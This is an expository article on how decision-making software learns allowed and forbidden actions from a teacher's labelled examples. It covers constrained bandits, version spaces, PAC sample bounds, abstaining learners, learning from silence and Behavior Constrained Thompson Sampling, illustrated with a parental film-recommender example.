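# Learning permitted and forbidden actions from a teacher's labelled examples

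## The decision problem, the teacher and the two kinds of error

Software that makes a series of decisions often has to respect limits that nobody has written down as rules. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, marks some actions as allowed and others as forbidden, and the software has to apply the same standard to cases the teacher never judged. The problem belongs mainly to machine learning, but also to machine ethics, which tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots.

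*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case, in which a parent sets up a family film account and gives examples of films that the children may and may not watch. The recommender must then choose from a large catalogue, most of which the parent has never looked at. It also receives a separate signal, such as the children's ratings, and some of the films they would rate highest may be ones the parent would forbid. In the paper's medical example, a doctor may not want a support system to recommend a drug that usually works, out of concern for the patient's quality of life.

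### Context, action, reward and permission

In each round the agent, here the recommender, observes a context x, which is the child watching, say an 8-year-old or a 15-year-old. It picks an action a, which is a film, and collects a reward r(x, a) between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled rating. A hidden permission function g(x, a) equals 1 if the teacher's standard permits that action in that context and 0 if it forbids it. This function splits all pairs of context and action into a permitted region and a forbidden region. A war film can be in the permitted region for the older child and in the forbidden region for the younger one.

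The constraint is the rule behind g, and a violation is an action taken in a context where the constraint forbids it. The agent does not know g, so it uses the teacher's examples to build an estimate, called the learned boundary. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies constraints of this kind as implicit because no accurate formula exists for checking them, so the agent has to learn a function to check them.

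The agent learns about reward and permission from different sources. After each film, the recommender sees the child's rating but not whether the parent would have approved, because Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the teacher may have left by then. Recommending more films therefore teaches the agent more about r but nothing about g.

### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

Without the question of permission, the problem is a contextual bandit, named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. In round t the agent sees the context xₜ, picks an action aₜ and learns the reward r(xₜ, aₜ), but it never learns what reward the other actions would have given. If the recommender offers the 8-year-old a cartoon and gets a rating of 0.7, that rating doesn't show how much she would have liked the nature documentary.

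Regret measures how much reward such an agent gives up against a stated comparison policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If bₜ is the action the comparison policy would have taken, then regret over T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ ( r(xₜ, bₜ) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ).

Suppose the best films on three evenings would have earned 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the recommender's choices earned 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The recommender's regret is 0.5. If the parent would have forbidden the 0.8 film, and the best permitted film that evening would have earned 0.6, then the regret against the best permitted choices is only 0.3. An agent that ignores the parent can earn more than any obedient policy, which makes its regret against the permitted choices negative, so low regret alone is not evidence that an agent stayed within its limits.

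To keep regret low, the agent has to divide its rounds between actions that have done well and actions it knows little about. Thompson sampling, a 1933 method first used in designing clinical trials, does this with random draws. The agent represents its belief about each action's average reward as a probability distribution. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest value. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The agent has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with two successes. If it always took the action with the best estimate, it would choose action 1 forever. Thompson sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each action is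 the best. It effectively ignores action 2, which is almost certainly worse than action 1, and keeps trying action 3.

That is sensible for reward but awkward for permission. Uncertainty about how much a child will enjoy a film is a reason to try it, but uncertainty about whether the parent would allow it is a reason to hold back, and the agent is likely to be uncertain about both when nobody in the house has seen the film. The agent would have little difficulty if it had a list of the permitted actions. Russo and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling copes well when the set of available actions changes from day to day. If a commuter hears about road closures before choosing a route, for example, the agent just takes the best draw among the open routes. But here the agent has only the parent's forty or fifty labels, which are not a full list of what is permitted.

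### When actions have consequences

A bandit treats each context as arriving regardless of what the agent did before. Often that is false. The first film of a trilogy may be fine for the 8-year-old, but once she has seen it she will ask for the third, which is not. A Markov decision process covers such cases: the agent is in a state sₜ, its action earns a reward, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Adding a cost and a limit gives a constrained Markov decision process. Leaving out the usual discounting of later rounds, the problem that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as among the most popular is

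maximise E( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) subject to E( Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ ξ,

where E is the expected value, c is a cost kept separate from the reward, and ξ is the limit. For the film account, let c be 1 for a forbidden film and 0 for a permitted one, and count over a month. With ξ = 0.5 the recommender may show, on average, one forbidden film every two months.

### Why a low reward will not do

Keeping the cost separate from the reward is more complicated than fining the agent for each violation, but a fine prevents a violation only if it exceeds the extra reward the agent would gain. Suppose a forbidden film would earn 0.9 and a permitted one 0.6. With a fine of 0.2, the forbidden film still earns 0.7, so an agent that maximises reward chooses it. With a fine of 0.5, it earns only 0.4, so the agent chooses the permitted film.

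A large enough fine prevents every violation in the simplest case. If rewards never exceed 1, each round stands alone, some permitted action is always available and the agent knows exactly what the parent forbids, any fine above 1 is enough. But gains can accumulate over time. If a forbidden first episode keeps a child watching for ten more evenings, each worth 0.3 more than the alternative, the total gain is 3, and a fine of 1.5 does not deter the recommender. A fine can also fail within a single round if the agent is unsure what is forbidden. When it thinks a film has a 10% chance of being forbidden, the expected fine is only 0.15, so it will take the risk for an extra 0.3 of enjoyment. Raising the fine to 100 makes the expected fine at a 1% chance equal to the largest possible reward, and the recommender then avoids nearly everything the parent did not explicitly approve.

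Any fixed fine sets an exchange rate between the child's enjoyment and the parent's standard, but the labels contain no such rate. Wachi and colleagues state that when reward and cost are discounted in the same way, the value of "reward plus λ times cost" equals the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost. If λ is negative and serves as the fine, enough reward always offsets a given amount of cost. Many algorithms for constrained problems do use this sum, but they adjust λ until the limit holds, so the designer specifies the limit rather than λ.

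Not every limit needs this treatment. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. They link these to what ethicists call absolute and prima facie duties. A parent's wish that the children see more documentaries is a soft constraint, and a bonus in the reward expresses it well enough. "No horror for the 8-year-old" is probably a hard one. The distinction can be hard to see in practice. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, the algorithm that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested on film data, combines a learned permission score with a reward score, using a weight set by the designer. Its constraint is therefore soft whenever the weight gives reward any influence.

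### False permission and false prohibition

A learned boundary can make two kinds of error. A false permission is a forbidden action that the boundary lets through, such as a slasher film that reaches the 8-year-old because the catalogue lists it as a comedy. A false prohibition is a permitted action that the boundary blocks, such as a gentle ghost story the parent would have allowed.

The two errors do different kinds of harm. A false prohibition loses the difference in reward between the blocked film and the next best one, which may be close to nothing in a large catalogue. A false permission lets the child see a film the parent set out to block, and that can't be undone. Neither error corrects itself once the teacher has gone, because the agent never offers the ghost story and so never finds out that it was harmless, and a good rating for the slasher film looks like success to the agent.

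If someone is willing to put numbers on the two errors, the right cut-off follows. Let a false permission cost L and a false prohibition cost G, and let p be the agent's probability that the film is forbidden. Showing it has an expected cost of pL and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)G, so the agent should block whenever

p > G / (G + L).

If L is nine times G, the agent blocks any film that is more than 10% likely to be forbidden. If L is ninety-nine times G, the cut-off falls to 1%. This again trades one kind of error against the other, so it suits a parent who can accept a rare mistake but not one who wants none.

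Too much caution can also do harm. A boundary that blocks the whole catalogue commits no false permissions, but it is useless. In medicine, wrongly forbidding an action may even be the worse error, since wrongly withholding a blood thinner can do more harm than wrongly giving it. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, that a decision not to act also has a moral side.

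### Four ways to teach

The parent's marks are labels, each a yes or no on one action in one context. A label is the most direct form of teaching because it gives the value of g at a single point. But a parent is likely to label only a small fraction of the points. A catalogue of 27,000 films and two children makes 54,000 pairs, and a patient parent might label a hundred of them.

A parent could instead look through the week's viewing history and say only whether the week was acceptable. This is a verdict on a whole course of action. If "acceptable" means that no forbidden film appeared, a good verdict shows that every film that week was permitted. A bad verdict on a week of five films shows only that at least one was forbidden, which leaves 31 possible combinations of forbidden films. The parent may also have objected to five frightening films in a row rather than to any single film.

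The parent might instead pick the films for a month while the recommender records the choices. If the parent makes no mistakes, these demonstrations contain only permitted actions. A film the parent never picked may be forbidden, dull or unknown to the parent, and telling these apart requires an assumption about what the parent was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, relies on such an assumption.

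The agent can also ask the parent about a film during use. The answer gives the same information as a label, but the agent chooses the film, so the parent's effort goes to films that are in doubt. This requires someone to be available to answer. Balakrishnan and colleagues had no such teacher in their recommendation phase and left querying to future work.

Rankings are a common form of feedback in training language models. An agent can learn from a ranking that one film is better than another, but not whether the parent would allow either of them.

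### Three demands on the agent

The weakest requirement is that the agent cross the boundary few times in total. Balakrishnan and colleagues write this total as E(T), the sum of the violations over T rounds. A recommender that shows a child forty forbidden films in its first 200 rounds and none in the next 10,000 does well by this measure, because its rate of violation tends to zero, even though the child has watched all forty films.

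The constrained Markov decision process above requires the agent to keep to its limit only on average. The average is taken over all possible outcomes, so violations can cluster in a few of them. A recommender that shows no forbidden films in nine weeks out of ten, and ten in the tenth week, meets a limit of one a week. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a stricter version, which requires the total cost to stay under the limit in every run, including runs in which the agent is still learning. Another strict version caps the probability of any violation.

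A limit on an average can enforce a cap on the probability of any violation, though it can be stricter than the cap requires. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to set such a limit for a robot that should avoid unsafe states over T + 1 steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Each unsafe step is assigned a value of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step a value of −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed this expected number, so it is also at most δ. However, a system can meet the cap on probability and still exceed the limit on the average. The recommender with one terrible week in ten has a 10% chance of any violation in a given week, but its expected number of violations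 is 1, well above the 0.1 that the average limit would allow.

The strictest requirement is that no round contains a violation. Wachi and colleagues express this as a cost that must stay at or below its threshold with probability 1 at every step. For a yes-or-no permission, the threshold is zero. They name planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses, where a single mistake can be irreversible. No learner can meet this requirement unless it starts out knowing at least one action that is certainly permitted, because otherwise its first action might be forbidden.

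### Examples and written rules

The parent could instead have written a rule such as "nothing with horror in it before the age of 12". Machine ethics researchers have long contrasted these two approaches. Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005) distinguishes top-down methods, which put an existing principle into software, from bottom-up methods, in which the machine learns how to act, and from hybrids of the two. Teaching by labelled example is bottom-up. GenEth, which *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) cites as an example, uses ethicists' decisions in a range of situations as its data. Delphi, the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), learns from the judgements of the general public.

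Written rules are easier to inspect and enforce than examples. But Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* that rules are hard to define precisely, can contradict one another and can miss preferences that people hold but cannot state. A parent may recognise an unsuitable film at once but be unable to say what makes it unsuitable. Examples capture some of these preferences, but they take many labels, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the machine may learn the wrong rule from them. If the three films that a parent blocked are all black-and-white horror films, "no horror" and "no black-and-white films" fit the labels equally well.

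## What a set of permitted and forbidden examples determines

One more label can decide between "no horror" and "no black-and-white films". If the parent approves a black-and-white comedy, the agent can rule out "no black-and-white films". But if the agent had also considered "no films made before 1960", the same label might not have ruled that out. So what a set of labels determines depends on which rules the agent was considering.

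Learning theorists call the set of candidate boundaries the hypothesis class. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with every label so far. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) takes this definition from work by Mitchell in 1977. An action is certainly permitted in a context if every boundary in the version space permits it, and certainly forbidden if every one forbids it. The remaining actions make up the undetermined region. This certainty depends on the true boundary being in the hypothesis class and every label being correct.

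### A single cut-off

Suppose each film has a fright score between 0 and 1, and a parent lets an 8-year-old watch every film up to a cut-off that the agent doesn't know. The parent permits a film at 0.3 and forbids one at 0.7. The agent can then be certain that every film at or below 0.3 is permitted and every film at or above 0.7 is forbidden, which leaves 0.4 of the range undetermined.

If scores are spread evenly, a randomly chosen film has a 60% chance of falling outside the undetermined region, in which case its label adds nothing. A question about a film at 0.5 halves the region whatever the answer. Five questions, each at the midpoint of what remains, shrink it from 0.4 to 0.0125. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the general rates for this problem. The error falls roughly as 1/n with n random examples and as 1/2ⁿ with n chosen questions. A helpful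 teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

The same two labels can determine less under a different hypothesis class. If the parent may also reject films as too babyish, the permitted scores form an interval with an unknown lower end. Films below 0.3 become undetermined, and the undetermined region grows from 0.4 to 0.7 of the range. If any set of scores could be the permitted one, the labels determine only the scores 0.3 and 0.7 themselves, so an agent that rules out no pattern in advance cannot generalise.

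### The smallest region that contains every approved film

A cautious agent treats undetermined actions as forbidden. For many hypothesis classes, this means permitting only the actions in the smallest region in the class that contains all the permitted examples. A unique smallest region exists when the class is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any regions in the class is also in the class. The class of rectangles with sides parallel to the axes has this property.

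Suppose the parent's true standard permits films that are aimed at ages 5 to 9 and last 40 to 110 minutes. The agent knows that the permitted region is a rectangle in age and running time but doesn't know its four limits. It draws the tightest box around the approved films. This box lies inside every rectangle that contains those films, including the true one if the labels are correct. The agent therefore makes no false permissions, and its only errors are false prohibitions near the edges, such as forbidding a 109-minute film when the longest approved one runs for 105.

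The number of labels needed to make those errors rare follows from a short calculation. Suppose the labelled films are independent random draws, and the agent wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that it wrongly blocks no more than a fraction ε of films drawn in the same way. With d features, a rectangle has 2d sides. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, mark off a strip just wide enough to hold a fraction ε/(2d) of all films. If at least one labelled film falls in each strip, the tightest box reaches into every strip, so all the wrongly blocked films lie within strips that together hold at most ε. One random film misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/(2d), and m films all miss it with probability

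(1 − ε/(2d))ᵐ ≤ exp(−mε/(2d)).

The probability that the films miss at least one of the 2d strips is at most 2d times this. Setting that product to at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

For d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 80 × ln 80, or about 351 labelled films. With ten features, the number rises to 2,397. Greater confidence takes relatively few extra films. With two features, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number only from 351 to 664, while halving ε doubles it.

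Guarantees of this form, with one number for accuracy and one for confidence, come from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which set out to explain how a machine could learn a concept without being explicitly programmed. The simple calculation overestimates the number of labels needed when d is large. *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* proves that the smallest consistent region achieves the best possible rate for every class closed under intersection. For rectangles, that rate is proportional to (2d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

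The guarantee against false permissions holds however the films were chosen, even if the parent labels only cartoons. But the limit on false prohibitions depends on which films are labelled, so a box trained only on cartoons may block most of the live-action films the parent would have allowed.

### Wrong labels and wrong shapes

Suppose the box covers ages 5 to 9 and 42 to 108 minutes, and the parent accidentally approves a 95-minute slasher film aimed at 17-year-olds. The box now runs from age 5 to age 17. It is three times as wide, and at least two-thirds of its area is wrongly permitted. Later approvals can't fix this, because the rule can only enlarge the box. A mistaken prohibition does no harm, since the rule doesn't use prohibitions.

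The more labels the parent gives, the more likely they are to make at least one mistake. If 175 of the 351 labelled films are really forbidden, and the parent wrongly approves 1% of forbidden films, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵, or about 83%. One defence is to ask the parent to confirm any approval that moves a side of the box, as the first wrong approval always does. Correct approvals move a side less often as they accumulate, so if the films come in random order, only about 20 of the 176 would need confirming on average. This check catches accidental approvals, but not one given because the parent confused the slasher film with another film of the same name.

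The rule can also fail when every label is correct. Suppose the parent permits films of up to 60 minutes for 9-year-olds and up to 110 minutes for 6-year-olds. If the parent approves a 55-minute film for a 9-year-old and a 105-minute film for a 6-year-old, the box expands to include a 105-minute film for a 9-year-old, which the parent forbids. As the parent correctly labels more films, the box grows and includes more of these forbidden films.

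A larger hypothesis class can avoid this. The agent could assume only that if the parent permits a film, any film of the same length or shorter, for the same age or younger, is fine too. It then blocks all other films, including the 105-minute film for age 9, but each approval covers fewer films. In the worst case, where every film aimed at an older age is also shorter, no approval covers any other film, so the agent learns nothing beyond the labels.

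### What forbidden examples add

If the permitted films form a rectangle and the labels are correct, the agent can ignore the prohibitions and still identify every film that is certain to be permitted. The tightest box around the permitted examples excludes all the prohibited ones, so it is in the version space, and no film outside it is certain to be permitted.

Prohibitions do establish what is certainly forbidden. To check a film, the agent adds it to the approved films, redraws the tightest box and looks for a blocked film inside. Suppose the original box covers ages 5 to 9 and 42 to 108 minutes, and the parent has blocked an 80-minute film for age 12. Any rectangle that contains the approved films and a 90-minute film for age 14 also contains the blocked film, so the film for age 14 is certainly forbidden. A 90-minute film for age 11 is undetermined. The difference doesn't matter to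 an agent that blocks both films, but one that can ask the parent should ask about the film for age 11.

Prohibitions can also expose a false assumption. Once the slasher film is mistakenly labelled as permitted, the box stretched to include it also contains the blocked film for age 12, so no rectangle fits all the labels and the version space is empty. The agent then knows that either a label or the assumed shape is wrong, but it can't tell which.

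In some classes, prohibitions also help the agent learn what is permitted. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a high score means a frightening film or a gentle one, so the permitted films could be on either side of the cut-off. If the teacher permits a film that scores 0.3, the agent can be certain only that films with that score are permitted. If the teacher also forbids a film that scores 0.7, the agent learns that the permitted films are on the low side, so every score below 0.3 must be permitted too.

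Approvals alone can show that a boundary is too narrow but never that it is too wide. Linguists know a version of this problem from Gold's 1967 formal analysis of language learning. A child who hears only correct sentences gets no direct evidence against a grammar that also allows incorrect ones. LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness* describes one response, that much of the mind's structure is innate. In the terms used here, the child would start with a small hypothesis class. The tightest-box rule avoids the problem by starting with a narrow boundary and widening it only when an approval requires it.

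### Learners that can answer "don't know"

An agent that blocks every undetermined film responds the same way whether it means "no" or "not sure". In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), Rivest and Sloan studied learners that produce a program with three possible answers: yes, no and "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if the program's yes and no answers are always right. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they also require that, with high probability, the learner's program gives that answer on only a small fraction of cases.

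Their learner keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the examples and answers only when all of them agree. To keep the list short enough to store, a teacher splits a complicated standard into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. Their example is a simplified version of American tax rules on who counts as a dependant. The learner first learns parts such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and then combinations of them. In each lesson, it uses an example only if the remaining candidates for each earlier part agree on it, so uncertainty about one part doesn't cause errors in the next.

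El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out how often such a learner has to abstain. They prove that no rule guaranteed to make no errors can answer more cases than the rule of answering only where the whole version space agrees. If a learner answers a case on which two surviving boundaries disagree, the one it contradicts may be the true one. With N candidate boundaries and m random labelled examples, the fraction of cases left unanswered is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

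(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 candidates, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is about 7.2%. For a learner that picks any consistent boundary and always answers, the standard bound on the error rate is (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m, or about 0.8%. The number of labels needed to rule out all errors therefore grows with N rather than ln N, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes no learner can do much better.

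Infinite classes can be worse. Suppose the boundary is a straight line, and all the films lie on two curved arcs that bulge towards each other, with the line passing between them. The agent is sure only of the polygon formed by the labelled points on each arc, and the rest of the arc lies outside that polygon. However many labels it collects, it can answer essentially no new case, so it can recognise no new permitted film. El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a useful guarantee, however, when the data form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The test for straight boundaries is simple. The agent adds the new case to its examples first as permitted and then instead as forbidden, and answers "don't know" if a line can separate the two kinds of example both times.

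These results assume random examples, but an agent's own choices often affect which cases it meets next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore introduces a framework, KWIK, in which an opponent may choose every case. The learner must either answer correctly or say "don't know" and then see the right answer, and the total number of "don't know" answers must be limited. With N candidates and correct labels, N − 1 "don't know" answers are enough, because each one eliminates at least one candidate. In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 "don't know" answers, while memorising the outcome for every group could take 1,024.

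A learner that must avoid both false permissions and false prohibitions can end up answering "don't know" very often. For example, a rule might permit a film only if it has a certain combination of tags, in a catalogue with n yes-or-no tags. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers for such a rule, or about 33,000 when n = 30. A learner that guesses "forbidden" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 31, all of them false prohibitions. An agent that only needs to avoid false permissions therefore has a much easier task, but the limit of 31 holds only if someone tells the agent each time it has wrongly blocked a film.

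When answers are noisy, the agent needs more of them before it can stop saying "don't know". Li and colleagues' method needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) observations to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. The agent would therefore need 738 answers to estimate how often a wavering parent would approve the same film, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence. It needs far fewer if the parent has a definite view and only makes occasional mistakes. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

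Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop both assumptions, so the labels may be noisy and the true boundary may lie outside the class. Their learner abstains in a region that shrinks as examples accumulate, and elsewhere it matches the best boundary in the class. This guarantee is weaker than matching the parent, because if even the best rectangle includes a forbidden corner, the learner can permit the films in that corner without abstaining.

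### How many examples a helpful teacher needs

The figure of 351 labels assumes films drawn at random. A parent who knows the boundary and picks the examples needs far fewer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of boundaries as the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to single out any boundary in the class. The examples must work for every learner that picks a boundary consistent with them, so the teacher and learner can't rely on a prearranged code.

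Identifying a rectangle on a grid takes 2 + 2d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. If the two dimensions are age in whole years and running time in whole minutes, the parent needs six films. Two approved films mark opposite corners, one for age 5 lasting 40 minutes and one for age 9 lasting 110. Four blocked films each lie one step outside a different side, one for age 4 lasting 40 minutes, one for age 5 lasting 39, one for age 10 lasting 110 and one for age 9 lasting 111. If the parent knows that the agent always chooses the smallest rectangle that contains the approved films, the two approved films are enough. But Gao, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) note that when the sides can fall at any rational number, no finite set of examples identifies a rectangle exactly in Goldman and Kearns's model.

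Goldman and Kearns also show how to teach a rule that combines several tags. Suppose there are 30 tags and the parent permits only animated films without gore or swearing. The parent first approves two films that share these three traits and differ on the other 27 tags, which shows that those 27 don't matter. The parent then blocks three films, each identical to the first approved film except in one of the three traits. These five examples are enough to determine the rule. A real catalogue is unlikely to contain such exact matches, but the principle still helps, because two films that differ in only one respect are more informative than three black-and-white horror films.

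Some standards take many examples to teach, even when the examples are well chosen. Suppose the agent knows only that the parent forbids at most one film in a catalogue of 27,000. If the parent forbids none, they must approve all 27,000 to show this, because each approval rules out only one possibility. If the agent knew that the parent forbids exactly one film, a single label on that film would be enough.

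### Defaults for actions that nobody mentioned

The agent still needs a policy for the films that the parent's labels leave undetermined. People who learn social rules face the same problem, and Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, describe two "closure principles" that could solve it. A learner may assume that anything not expressly forbidden is permitted, which they call a principle of Liberty, or that anything not expressly permitted is forbidden.

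How the teacher chose the examples can favour one principle over the other. A parent who hands over a list of twelve banned films probably means that all other films are allowed, since listing the thousands of permitted films would be impractical. If the parent instead lists twelve approved films for a sleepover, they probably mean that only those are allowed. Both inferences assume that the parent meant the list to be complete. They don't work for a random sample, where a film is unlabelled only because it wasn't drawn. A mixed list of approvals and prohibitions doesn't clearly favour either default.

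Later work extends the question from permission to obligation. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) ran two studies with adults and children to find out whether people use obligation rules in the same way as permission rules, and how early in life they can draw such inferences. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) also examines adults' and children's inferences about obligations in novel cases. An agent that learns only a permitted region can represent an obligation only by forbidding every alternative.

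Software shouldn't necessarily fill the gap the way people do, since its mistakes may do more harm. Any errors on undetermined films are false permissions under Liberty and false prohibitions under the opposite default. Safe bandit algorithms use both defaults, one to define an optimistic set of actions and the other a pessimistic set. An agent with probabilities can also choose a point in between. In the fright-score example, suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A film at score x in that range is then forbidden with probability (x − 0.3)/0.4. With the earlier 10% threshold, for false permissions nine times as bad as false prohibitions, the agent permits scores up to 0.34. If the two errors were equally bad, it would permit scores up to 0.5.

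### When the teacher says nothing

A teacher can be silent by leaving a film unlabelled or by watching the agent act without reacting. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, show that the second kind of silence can carry as much information as explicit praise or punishment, but its meaning depends on the teacher's habits.

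In user studies by Loftin and colleagues, people trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared at one of twelve positions, the dog moved in one of four directions, and the person could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues classified 125 cases as reward-focused, meaning people usually rewarded correct moves but did nothing after wrong ones. In 93 cases people usually responded to both, in six they responded mainly to wrong moves, and in three they rarely responded at all. These counts total 227, but only 169 people took part, so each case is presumably a training session rather than a person.

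Their algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), uses three numbers to describe a teacher. The teacher misjudges a move with probability η, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is therefore

- (1 − η)μ₊ + ημ₋ after a correct move
- ημ₊ + (1 − η)μ₋ after a wrong move.

For a reward-focused teacher with η = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct move and 0.86 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about six times as likely after a wrong move, and the algorithm treats it as a mild punishment. For a teacher who mainly punishes, the two values swap and silence counts as approval. When μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the move was correct. The algorithm chooses the behaviour that makes the whole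 history of responses most likely, so one mistaken reward doesn't cause a lasting error the way a mistaken approval does with the tightest box. With η = 0.05, a reward multiplies the odds that a move was correct by 19, and one punishment for the same move cancels it.

In the first user study, the dog learned all twelve correct moves in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with a method that ignored silence, and 19% with one that treated silence as a reward of zero. The last two methods also treated rewards and punishments as numbers to add up, so the gap isn't due only to how they handled silence. A second study tested I-SABL, a version that infers the teacher's habits during training. The dog learned all the correct moves in 50% of sessions with I-SABL, compared with 23% with SABL. Many people gave up early. Only 71 of the 126 participants in the first study and 26 of the 43 in the second finished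 training at least one dog.

Loftin and colleagues then used simulated teachers to test how misreading a teacher's silence affects a learner. In a grid world with goals and obstacles, the learner had to identify which of 192 behaviours the teacher wanted. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL, infers habits | SABL, assumes responses to both | SABL, assumes mainly rewards | SABL, assumes mainly punishments |
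|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 44.4 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Mainly rewards | 68.7 | 152.8 | 65.0 | failed in most runs |
| Mainly punishes | 76.2 | 190.9 | failed in most runs | 51.3 |

A learner that treated silence as uninformative took longer but still found the right behaviour, while one that mistook disapproving silence for approval, or the reverse, usually failed. The teacher who mainly punished needed to give I-SABL only about 15 explicit responses on average, because I-SABL correctly interpreted silence as approval.

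The most dangerous mistake for a film recommender is to treat an absent parent as one who mainly punishes. If the parent has stopped checking the viewing history, forbidden films draw no complaints, and a recommender that counts silence as approval becomes more confident after each one that such films are permitted.

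## Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling: labels first, rewards afterwards

If the parent will not be around to judge each film, the recommender can collect all its labels before it starts. Balakrishnan and colleagues designed Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling (BCTS) for this case. The agent spends N rounds with a teacher, then T rounds earning rewards without one. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) first presented the system as a film recommender with an interactive interface. According to VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics*, parents could use a slider to balance their own standard against the child's preferences.

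### Two phases

In each teaching round, the agent receives a context and picks an action. The teacher labels only that action, with 1 if it is permitted and 0 if it is forbidden. The agent does not use rewards yet.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways for the agent to choose these actions. In the first, the agent runs Thompson sampling with the label in place of the reward, so it soon concentrates on actions the teacher approves. In the second, it picks actions at random.

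In the recommendation phase, the agent keeps updating its beliefs about reward, but its beliefs about which actions are permitted stay as they were when the teaching ended.

### One linear score for reward and one for permission

BCTS extends the linear form of Thompson sampling analysed in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012). A context is a vector x of d numbers. For a film, each number might be 1 if the film belongs to a certain genre and 0 if it doesn't. The agent assumes that the expected reward of action a is a weighted sum of these numbers, μₐ·x, with unknown weights μₐ for each action. It models permission the same way, with a separate set of weights.

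After taking action a in context x and seeing reward r, the agent updates three quantities:

Bₐ ← Bₐ + x xᵀ

fₐ ← fₐ + r x

μ̂ₐ = Bₐ⁻¹ fₐ

Bₐ starts as the identity matrix and fₐ as zero. The agent's belief about μₐ is a normal distribution with mean μ̂ₐ and covariance v²Bₐ⁻¹, where the constant v controls the spread of the random draws. During teaching, the agent applies the same updates to the permission weights, with the label in place of the reward r.

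For example, with a single feature that always equals 1, B is 1 + n after n labels, the estimate is the sum of the labels divided by 1 + n, and the standard deviation is v/√(1 + n). Four approvals give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.45v, and 99 approvals give 0.99 with 0.1v. An action with no labels has an estimate of 0, the value for a forbidden action, but it has the largest standard deviation, so a high draw can make it look permitted.

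Agrawal and Goyal's guarantee requires the expected reward to be a weighted sum of the features, though the rewards don't have to follow a normal distribution. Permission often can't be expressed as a weighted sum. If a parent forbids horror films and thrillers, a horror thriller is no more forbidden than a plain horror film, but a weighted sum adds the penalties for both genres.

### The weight as a price

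In each recommendation round, the agent draws reward weights and permission weights for every action, turns them into two scores, and picks the action with the highest value of

σ · (reward score) + (1 − σ) · (permission score).

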